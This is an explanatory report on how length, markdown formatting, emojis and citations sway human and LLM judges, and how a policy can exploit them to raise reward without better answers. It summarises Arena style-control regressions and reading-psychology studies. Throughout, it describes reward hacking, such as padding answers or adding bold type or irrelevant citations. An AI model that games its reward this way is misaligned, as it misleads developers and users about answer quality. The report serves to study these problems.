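# Formatting, layout and visual salience as channels for reward hacking

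## How can the look of an answer become a target for training?

In AI training, reward hacking means raising a measured score without the improvement the score was meant to track. Developers train and rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements of their answers by people or other language models. These judges respond to length, headings, bold type, lists and emojis as well as to what the answers say, so one of the ways a model can raise its score without giving better answers is to change how they look. Human judges may respond to these features because of visual salience, the degree to which part of a page draws the eye by standing out from its surroundings, or because they tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness.

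### From two answers to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then learns from example conversations to follow instructions. Neither stage teaches it which of two acceptable answers people prefer, so developers collect preference data. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks one, and the dataset records that answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the other answer, since both may be correct or both wrong. Lambert also reproduces a pair of answers, very close in content, that an early ChatGPT asked him to compare. With a pair like that, a rater has little besides wording and layout on which to base a choice.

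The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the judge receives a question and two candidate answers and returns a verdict of A, B or tie, with its reasoning. Both human raters and LLM judges are in common use. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists two open preference datasets that rely on GPT-4-class judges, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, and two that rely on human raters, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

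Training needs verdicts on far more new answers than human raters could read. Developers therefore use the preference data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that, according to the course slides *Lecture 8*, became the backbone of reward modelling. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

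$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the gap is 0.5. Since $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61, the formula gives 1 divided by 1.61, or about 0.62, which means raters are predicted to prefer A 62% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

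Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until, under the formula, its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This step can lead the model to reward the look of an answer. If raters compared many pairs of answers with the same content, one with bold type and one without, and picked the bold one 62% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices would have to value bold type at about half a point. That half point would count as much as half a point for supplying a missing fact. The data don't distinguish the two, because they record which answer raters chose but not why. The same thing can happen in real datasets, though they are less tidy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and a reward model can learn from this to treat length as a sign of quality.

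Last comes the policy, the model that writes the answers and that developers now train to raise its reward. They do not usually let it chase the reward without limit. The standard target, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, set out along with the rest of the pipeline, is

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \eta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

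where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\eta$ sets the price of moving.

A reward can be used in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without changing the model that wrote them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them, and moves the policy in small steps towards the ones that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so it needs no separate reward model. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new pairs and a reward model keeps labelling them. Rubric-based reinforcement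 learning replaces the overall score with a weighted checklist for each prompt, and an LLM judge marks each item as met or not met.

A checklist reward adds up the weights of the rubric items that an answer meets. If a rubric has three desirable items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two earns 8 out of 10, or 0.8. A rubric spells out what a good answer contains instead of relying on vague preferences. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and a judge can apply it loosely.

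### Presentation and substance

An answer's presentation is how it looks on the page: its length, headers, bold type, lists, emojis, links and layout. Its substance is what it says, which includes whether it is correct, relevant, complete and useful. Asked how to brew green tea, a model might reply in one sentence:

> Heat the water to 80 °C, steep the leaves for two minutes, and then remove the leaves.

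Or it might reply with a list:

> - **Heat** the water to 80 °C.
> - **Steep** the leaves for two minutes.
> - **Remove** the leaves.

Two answers that give the same instructions in the same order but differ in presentation form a matched pair. Such pairs are the cleanest way to measure how much a judge rewards presentation. Soumik built 50 of them, each with a markdown version and a plain prose version. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie, so a consistent preference for either format counts as bias.

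Markdown is the notation that produces the list above. It consists of ordinary keyboard symbols that a chat window turns into headers, bold type and lists. In its raw form, the same answer looks like this:

```
- **Heat** the water to 80 °C.
- **Steep** the leaves for two minutes.
- **Remove** the leaves.
```

People usually see the rendered page, where bold type replaces the symbols that mark it. A reward model or judge that takes only text receives the hyphens and asterisks themselves. Researchers also measure formatting at this level; *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, quantifies bold type by counting the double asterisks in an answer. A bold word may catch a reader's eye on a rendered page, but nothing stands out visually to a text-only judge, so its preference for bold presumably comes from associations it learned in training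 between those symbols and good answers.

Presentation and substance are harder to separate in practice than in the tea example, especially when answers differ in length, because a longer answer often says more. Lambert prints replies from two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained only to follow instructions wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version also trained with DPO wrote a short introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert judges the information similar, though the second reply is longer and its lists contain some items that the first lacks. More broadly, he considers style "intertwined with what the information is", which is a fair warning against treating all formatting as decoration.

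### When formatting counts as reward hacking

Researchers define reward hacking differently, and the differences matter for formatting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it broadly, as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which requires that optimizing the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if, after training on the proxy, it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did.

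A policy might learn to raise its score by putting bold type in every answer, and otherwise stay the same. If this neither helps nor harms readers, *Correlated Proxies* would not count it as hacking, because the true reward has not fallen, but *EvalSafetyGap* would. The broader definition in *EvalSafetyGap* is more useful for formatting, because a score that rises while quality stays the same misleads anyone who relies on it. A developer who sees the reward rise by half a point cannot tell whether the answers have improved or just contain more bold type.

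Lambert explains that an over-optimized model improves on the proxy, on new examples as well as old, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. The problem is commonly called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Choosing the proxy more carefully is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The theorem doesn't establish how often training runs go wrong, because it concerns what is possible across all policies.

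Whether formatting counts as reward hacking depends on what it does for the reader. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert compares models' answers to 16 shared prompts before and after preference training. The earlier answers tend to be unbroken prose. The later ones keep the same facts but open with a definition and continue with headers and numbered lists, which he finds easier to read and use. This is one expert's judgment, not a test of comprehension. But if a list helps a reader find the right step faster, rewarding the list rewards something the developers wanted, so it isn't hacking.

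Other formatting is neutral but still earns a reward. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to sort a news headline into one of seven categories. Both answers read only "Arts & Culture", but one was in bold, and that one was preferred. Emphasis seems to give the reader nothing when it covers the whole answer, so earning a reward for it is hacking in the broad sense.

Formatting is most harmful when it hides a worse answer. *HARVE* (2026) includes a style-over-substance category in its taxonomy of reward hacking, described as "Polish masks errors", and the first entry is a fluent response that is factually wrong. In this case the true reward also falls, because the reader gets the worse of two answers. A policy that learned to produce such answers in place of better ones would count as reward hacking under every definition above.

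It is sometimes hard to tell whether formatting helps the reader or masks a weaker answer. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two solutions to a problem about the shadow of a 60-metre building with the sun 22° above the horizon. Both solutions reached the correct length, about 148.5 metres, but one was slightly more rigorous, and GPT-4 at first preferred it. When the researchers changed only the weaker solution's formatting, by adding bold type, GPT-4 ranked that one higher. They present this as style overriding content. However, GPT-4 cited readability, and a reader who wanted only the number might well agree with it. Settling the question requires evidence about what readers got from each version. The judge's preference cannot supply that evidence, because the preference itself is in doubt.

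Presentation is an easy target for training because a model can change it more easily than it can improve the content. It can add bold type to any answer, on any subject, whether or not it understands the question. To improve the content, it needs a fact it did not have or a step of reasoning it could not carry out, and what it needs changes from one prompt to the next. If bold type is worth half a point during training, it earns that half-point in physics, cookery and law alike, and every batch of answers pushes the policy the same way, while gains from better content are scattered and slow to arrive. Zhang and colleagues also note that changing an answer's format is usually easier for a model than making the answer better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number,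 which preserves easily measured traits such as length better than subtle ones such as conciseness. Lambert, discussing a different failure, ChatGPT's spell of flattering its users in April 2025, offers the intuition that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move". If raters favor bold type and length even slightly, those are among the easiest objectives for a policy to find.

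## How much do human raters favour longer and more formatted answers?

Human raters modestly but consistently prefer longer answers. They also tend to prefer answers with more headers, lists and bold type, but most of that tendency disappears when the comparison accounts for length. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

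Zhang and colleagues compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 pairs from a public release of Arena votes. The winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160, so the winners were about 20% longer. Bold type and lists were also more common among the winners. In pairs judged by GPT-4, the preference for these features was usually stronger than in the human votes. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, which the human voters did not. Links were rare in the Arena data, appearing in about 1% of both winners and losers.

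These counts mix the effect of an answer's length with the effect of which model wrote it. If the strongest models also write longer answers, winning answers will be longer on average even if no voter cares about length. Arena tries to correct for this in its own analysis.

### How Arena's style control works

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models and votes on which is better. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes. Here the formula compares the strengths of two models instead of the rewards of two answers, so each model gets a single strength, $\beta$, that covers all its answers.

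Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, plus a record of which side won. For its public scores, Arena multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1000 to match the range of chess ratings. Arena calls this step purely cosmetic, since the rescaling changes no prediction.

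LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran the site. The method adds four terms to the same regression:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{lists}}\big)$$

As in reward modelling, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a gap into a probability. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ is that difference's weight in the regression. If longer answers win more often than expected from the two models' strengths, the length coefficient $\gamma_1$ is positive. A model that won partly because its answers were long then gets a lower $\beta$ than before.

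LMSYS defines each difference as

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{a_{\text{left}} - a_{\text{right}}}{a_{\text{left}} + a_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold elements or lists in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the fraction is 20/1020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the fraction is 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens.

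The fraction works better for length than for markup. If one answer has no bold type, the fraction is 1, its largest possible value, whether the other answer has one bold phrase or thirty. In such pairs the regression cannot distinguish light formatting from heavy, so its coefficients are weak evidence of how voters react to an answer covered in bold.

The LMSYS post does not explain the "normalize" step. In such regressions, normalizing usually means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. One unit would then be a typical gap between two answers on that feature, which would make the coefficients roughly comparable.

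### Length counts for much more than markup

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis and added the number of emojis in each answer and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table compares its coefficients with those LMSYS obtained in 2024, with and without length in the regression. The last column converts the 2025 coefficients into the probability that an answer one unit ahead on a feature wins, when the two models are equally strong and the answers otherwise match.

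| Feature | 2024, markdown only | 2024, length and markdown | 2025, with emojis and tone | Win probability, one unit ahead (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.0039 | 49.9% |

With equal strengths, only the length term in the formula above remains, and $\sigma(0.2381)$ is about 0.56. An answer one unit longer than its rival should win 56% of the time instead of 50%, and an answer two units longer should win about 62%. A six-point advantage is modest, but a model can gain it on almost any prompt.

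Markup has little further effect. An answer one unit ahead on each of headers, lists and bold type would win 51.6% of the time. In the invented reward model example, bold type earned half a point, which is far larger than any effect in these votes.

The 2024 columns suggest why markup looks more powerful in simple counts. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length cut that by nearly three-quarters and cut the coefficient for bold by about two-thirds. Adding the markdown features only lowered the length coefficient from 0.267 to 0.249. Formatted answers presumably tend to be longer, so a regression without length attributes to formatting some wins that length predicts better. This doesn't prove that voters overlook lists, because when two features usually occur together, the regression can only divide the credit by how well each one predicts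 the votes.

Emojis made almost no difference, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found in the earlier votes. The emoji coefficient stayed close to zero, at −0.0048, when Chen and colleagues removed length and markdown from the regression. Tone had about as large an effect as markup, with coefficients of 0.0285 for very positive answers and −0.0258 for neutral ones.

These are the latest style coefficients that Arena has published in its posts on the subject. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses the extended regression for style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which runs to late October, records several changes of method but gives no new values for length or markdown. Anyone with recent votes could estimate new values using LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which contains the site's public ranking code and a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Until then,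 the available figures describe votes on models that newer ones have since replaced.

Voters also respond to things other than substance and presentation. According to the log, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through in 2026. In those votes, it found that the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

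### The same pattern on a second platform

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that the company, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs inside a chat application. While a user is chatting with one model, the application occasionally offers a comparison with another, randomly selected model and hides both names. The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

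The left answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, but 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures do not add up to 100%, probably because users could also declare a tie. If we exclude ties and assume that an answer's side made no difference, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

Showdown's 77% is much higher than Arena's 56%, but the two numbers measure different things. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, longer than most entire chat answers. The Showdown figures are raw win rates, not adjusted for which model wrote each answer. Under Arena's 2025 coefficient, an answer would have to be about five units longer than the other to win 77% of the time. Differences between the models, or between the contents of very short and very long answers, probably explain a good part of the Showdown result.

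Scale AI also fitted a regression with style terms. Preference rose with an answer's length, its number of markdown elements and the time it took to load, though the company reports only the direction of these effects, not their coefficients. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, provide some unplanned support for the markdown result. They formatted their answers inconsistently when Scale AI called them through the API, and the company showed users the answers as they were returned. Both models ranked low, and both gained points once the regression controlled for markdown. Scale AI treats the inconsistent formatting as a possible confounder in its ranking, since the models may have lost votes for other reasons too.

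Most voters took part only occasionally, with about 60% making three or fewer comparisons. They were younger and better educated than the general public. Their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree, so a lack of schooling is unlikely to explain their preference for longer answers.

### When length competes with accuracy

Votes on real models rarely show whether people would choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. Wu and Aji (2023) designed an experiment to test this in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge. Six kinds were about 100 words long: correct answers, answers with one minor factual error, with several minor errors or with several major ones, and answers with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. The other six kinds were the same but about 50 words long.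 The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that did not fit their description.

The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer to a question about how to deal with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, on all 40 questions, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had strong records on the site and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Another 20 raters, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

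The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess. All ratings start at 1000, and a side rated $d$ points higher than its opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ on average, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
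| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, giving the long answers an expected score of about 58%. The experts instead rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, giving them an expected score of about 69%.

Experts still rated longer answers higher, by about 154 points on average across the six kinds of answer, compared with about 93 points for the crowd. The groups differed far more in how they treated mistakes. Several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points among the experts but only 66 among the crowd. Wu and Aji conclude from a separate breakdown of choices by length that the experts had the weakest length bias of all the judges they tested, human or machine. Neither measure of the experts' length preference is very precise, because some kinds of answer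 had as few as 28 expert comparisons.

The crowd's result came at least partly from a failure to notice errors, not only from a taste for length. When the workers rated accuracy separately from helpfulness and language in a second round, they gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955 for accuracy, against 963 for short correct ones. Differences in length are easy to see, whereas finding a false statement takes attention and some knowledge. If a developer trains a reward model on choices like these, length will predict the raters' picks more reliably than accuracy will.

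The experiment doesn't completely separate presentation from content. A correct answer of 100 words can contain more advice than a correct answer of 50, so some of the preference for the longer version may be sensible. The preference for long answers with major errors over short correct ones is harder to defend.

### Citations win votes even when they are irrelevant

Chatbots that search the web offer voters another visible sign of quality, the links beside claims. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 such models over seven weeks in spring 2025, using a separate section of the Arena site. They included normalized differences between answers in a Bradley-Terry regression, much as LMSYS had done.

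Length again had a positive coefficient of 0.334, or a 58% win probability for each unit. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, or about 55%. People could have good reason to want more sources, so the researchers checked whether the sources supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. They then gave each type of citation its own term in the regression.

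Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a one-unit increase in either corresponded to a win probability of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, who generally do not distinguish a source that supports a claim from one that doesn't.

Some of the citations classed as "irrelevant" pointed to pages on a related subject, or to pages from which the model had inferred slightly more than the text supported. A voter might reasonably find such pages useful. But a voter who opened the links and relied on them would surely give more credit for real support than these coefficients show. The simplest explanation is that many voters count the links, or just notice them, without opening them.

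The difference in setting may explain why this result differs from Zhang and colleagues' finding that people do not share GPT-4's preference for links. Links were rare in the ordinary chats they counted, and many of the prompts gave no reason to want one. People who choose a search tool expect sources, and an answer to a simple factual question in Search Arena carried 5.7 citations on average. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default, because it had noticed that response style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

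### Raters do not all want the same thing

All of these coefficients are averages over many people and prompts, so opposite preferences can cancel out. If half of all voters liked lists and the other half disliked them equally, the coefficient for lists would be close to zero, even though lists decided many individual votes. The tiny markup coefficients on Arena are consistent with either such a split or general indifference.

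How much raters favour longer answers depends partly on the question. In Search Arena, the length coefficient was 0.334 overall but less than half that, 0.156, for prompts that asked for a simple fact.

Voters also differ in which models they prefer. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied the 115 most active users, each with at least 25 votes, in an early public set of Arena votes. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry method, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

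The second figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. The average user in the study asked about 59 questions, and the dataset covers 20 models, so each model would appear around six times per user if appearances were spread evenly. Rankings based on so few votes are noisy, and noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero even if all users had the same taste. The two methods used the same votes, so the gap between their results also suggests noise, although Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley-Terry may be more sensitive to individual preferences. Their analysis of style covers how users write prompts, so it doesn't show whether those users disagree about headers and lists.

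Raters disagree enough to matter for training. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained on pooled votes learns a compromise between raters' preferences, and a policy trained on that reward model will give users who wanted a short answer the same long one as everyone else.

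### Longer answers may also be better

Votes cannot establish how much of the preference for length is bias. The regression controls for each model's average strength, but not for differences in quality among a model's own answers. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, they will win more often on merit, and the length coefficient will include that effect. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

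The weaker effect of length on factual questions fits this more charitable account, since voters gave less credit for length where there was less to add. The irrelevant citations in Search Arena and the crowd ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment fit it poorly, because people rewarded the appearance of thoroughness without the substance. Each account probably explains some of the votes.

Such coefficients are easy to misread, as loading time shows. Showdown users seemed to prefer answers that took longer to arrive, though they probably did not enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but also allows that some unmeasured factor could explain the correlation. Unmeasured factors could also account for part of the length coefficient. The 56% figure overstates how much people prefer length for its own sake if longer answers are better on average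 in ways the regression does not capture, and understates it if they contain more padding or mistakes. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, which could isolate the effect of presentation by changing it while leaving an answer's content alone.

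## Why does layout sway readers, and when does it help them?

For decades, psychologists have run the kind of experiment that LMSYS hoped to run, changing only how a text is presented. They have found that layout affects where people look and which parts of a text they remember. It improves overall learning only in some conditions, and its effect on what people believe is small and disputed. Readers often prefer an emphasized text even when it hasn't helped them.

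### Emphasis draws the eye

A highlighted word attracts attention before anyone has read it, whether or not it is important. Psychologists call this the isolation effect, or the von Restorff effect, after Hedwig von Restorff, who described it in 1933. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2007 experiment in which Ed Chi and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read plain and highlighted text. About half of the fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in words, landed on highlighted areas. Judging how strongly the highlights attracted attention would require knowing how much of the page they covered, which the 2024 paper doesn't report.

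In the researchers' own experiment, 12 volunteers read articles about animals. ChatGPT had written the articles, and the researchers had edited them to about 100 words each. Each person read five articles in plain text, five with highlighted terms and five with small icons beside the terms. The highlights and icons marked about half the facts in an article. After each article, the reader answered a question about one fact from memory.

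Readers' eyes made longer jumps in the highlighted articles than in the plain ones, which is consistent with moving from one highlight to the next. They answered about 40% of the questions correctly after highlighted text and 50% after text with icons, with plain text in between. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet almost all of the readers preferred text with visual elements, and some said it helped them memorize. The researchers conclude that their results support earlier evidence that such emphasis improves memory, but their recall scores don't support this. However, a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest benefit.

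### Marked words are easier to remember, sometimes at the expense of the rest

Robert Fowler and Anne Barker ran a larger test of highlighting in 1974. Econlib (2015) reprints a description of it from Dunlosky and colleagues' review of study techniques. Undergraduates had an hour to study about 8,000 words of magazine articles on boredom and city life. One group of students only read, a second highlighted whatever they liked, and a third received copies that the second group had marked. A week later, everyone reviewed the articles for ten minutes and then took a 54-question multiple-choice test.

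Neither highlighting group beat the group that only read. The students who did their own highlighting did better on questions about the passages they had marked, and slightly worse on questions about the rest. Students who received already highlighted copies gained less from the highlights. They are the closest match to chatbot users, whose answers arrive already bolded.

Lorch (1989), in *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*, found a similar pattern across many experiments. He defines signals as devices that emphasize part of a text's content or structure without adding to the content, which is close to what this report means by presentation. Underlining, colour and capitals usually improved memory for the words they marked. Memory for the remaining text usually stayed the same or got worse, with a couple of exceptions. Readers tended to remember both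 marked and unmarked material less well in two experiments that marked four or five kinds of content with different combinations of colour, typeface and underlining. Lorch suggests that such cues help only when readers can easily grasp what they mean. An answer that scatters bold type, emojis and nested bullets without a clear system may have the same problem.

The benefit of highlighting also depends on who chooses what to mark. According to a forum post at NSTA, an association of science teachers, a meta-analysis by Ponce, Mayer and Méndez found that highlighting by an instructor improved both memory and comprehension, for high-school and college students alike. When readers did their own highlighting, only memory improved, and only among college students, probably because inexperienced readers often mark the wrong things. The finding on instructors' highlighting is more encouraging than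 the 1974 result, in which the ready-made highlights came from other students.

A chatbot could guide readers as an instructor would by putting the most important words in bold. But if the reward favours bold type regardless of which words are bold, it gives the policy no reason to choose the important ones.

### Headings help most when a text is complicated

Headings cover more text than a bold word, and they show how a text is organized. Lorch found good evidence that headings modestly improve memory for a text and help people find specific information faster, whether or not they have read the text before. At the time, researchers had hardly studied how headings affect attention. Later experiments, reviewed in Lorch (2013), found that headings draw readers' attention to a text's topics and give them a fuller and more accurate picture of how those topics fit together.

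The benefit of layout depends on how complex the text's structure is. In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch asked college students to read a text with or without headings, overviews and summaries, and then to write down what they remembered. These aids made no difference when the topics had a simple structure. When the structure was complex, they changed both which content students recalled and how they organized it. A three-sentence chatbot answer probably has too simple a structure for headers to help.

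Outlines can also help readers remember and understand a text. Ponce, Mayer and Méndez (2023), in *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text*, found that a ready-made outline raised memory scores by about 0.6 standard deviations and comprehension scores by roughly half as much. If scores follow a bell curve, an average reader given an outline would score higher than about 73% of those without one on memory and about 62% on comprehension. But an outline also restates some of the content, so not all of the gain comes from layout.

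### Easy reading may make a claim seem truer

A reader may also trust a text because it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and Schwarz (2023) describes it as a basis for judgements of both beauty and truth. A text can therefore seem both beautiful and true even when the ease comes from something incidental, such as the colour of the letters.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small,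 at about 0.13 standard deviations, but Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes text feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

That conclusion now looks too strong. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment in which colour contrast affected judgements of truth. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they did not judge them truer. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

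Contrast has a much clearer effect on how text looks. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) showed people trivia statements in high or low contrast. Half of the statements reworded something the participants had read earlier in the session. Participants rated either how true a statement was or how pretty it looked, from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 264 participants. The second had 102, who learned which rating to give only after the statement had disappeared, so they had to attend to both its content and its looks. The table shows how much contrast and repetition each changed the average rating.

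| Change | Truth, first experiment | Looks, first experiment | Truth, second experiment | Looks, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast instead of low | +0.10 | +1.00 | +0.24 | +1.28 |
| Familiar content instead of new | +0.43 | no significant effect | +0.82 | +0.16 |

High contrast raised ratings of looks five to ten times as much as it raised ratings of truth. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and mostly use the kind that suits the question. This suggests that when a rater chooses the better of two chatbot answers, and so judges everything at once, a tidy look can count in an answer's favour without making its claims any more believable.

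The contrast experiments probably exaggerate how much bold type could sway readers by making text easier to see, because their low-contrast statements were hard to read, while a chat window normally shows both answers in the same legible colours. Lists and headers might make an answer easier to understand, which would be closer to the effect of familiar content, but none of these experiments tested that.

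### Attractive screens look easier to use

Designers have found a similar link between looks and judgements of ease of use. In *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (Kurosu and Kashimura, 1995), 26 people each arranged the same buttons and displays on a cash machine screen. Then 252 students rated how beautiful the layouts were and how easy to use they looked. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.589. By contrast, most of the seven features that designers believed made a machine easier to use, such as a cancel key placed well away from the number keys, had little connection with how usable a layout looked.

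The exception was arranging the number keys in a familiar pattern, which had an association of 0.730 with apparent ease of use, higher than the figure for beauty. So the students did respond to at least one feature with a practical purpose.

Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and apparent usability*, repeated the research in Israel and again found very high correlations between how attractive a screen looks and how usable it seems. Beauty may make a screen seem usable, but the correlations could also arise because people find a screen attractive when it looks easy to use, or because a third feature produces both impressions.

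Experiments that vary looks and usability separately have given mixed results. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* reviews several of them. In 2000, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar found that even after people had used an interface, its looks affected their usability ratings and its actual usability did not. In 2012, by contrast, Tuch and colleagues found that an online shop's looks did not affect usability ratings before use, and that people who had struggled with the less usable version then rated it as less attractive. The paper's own experiment tested four versions of a website for patients of a fictitious medical practice, with participants using the site on four occasions. Usability ratings depended on how usable the site was, and its looks made no detectable difference.

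These results suggest that experience can correct a first impression, though it doesn't always. People who vote on chatbot answers often lack that experience. They can prefer a recipe without cooking it, or code without running it, so their votes may reflect how useful an answer looks more than how well it works.

### Is a taste for formatting a mistake?

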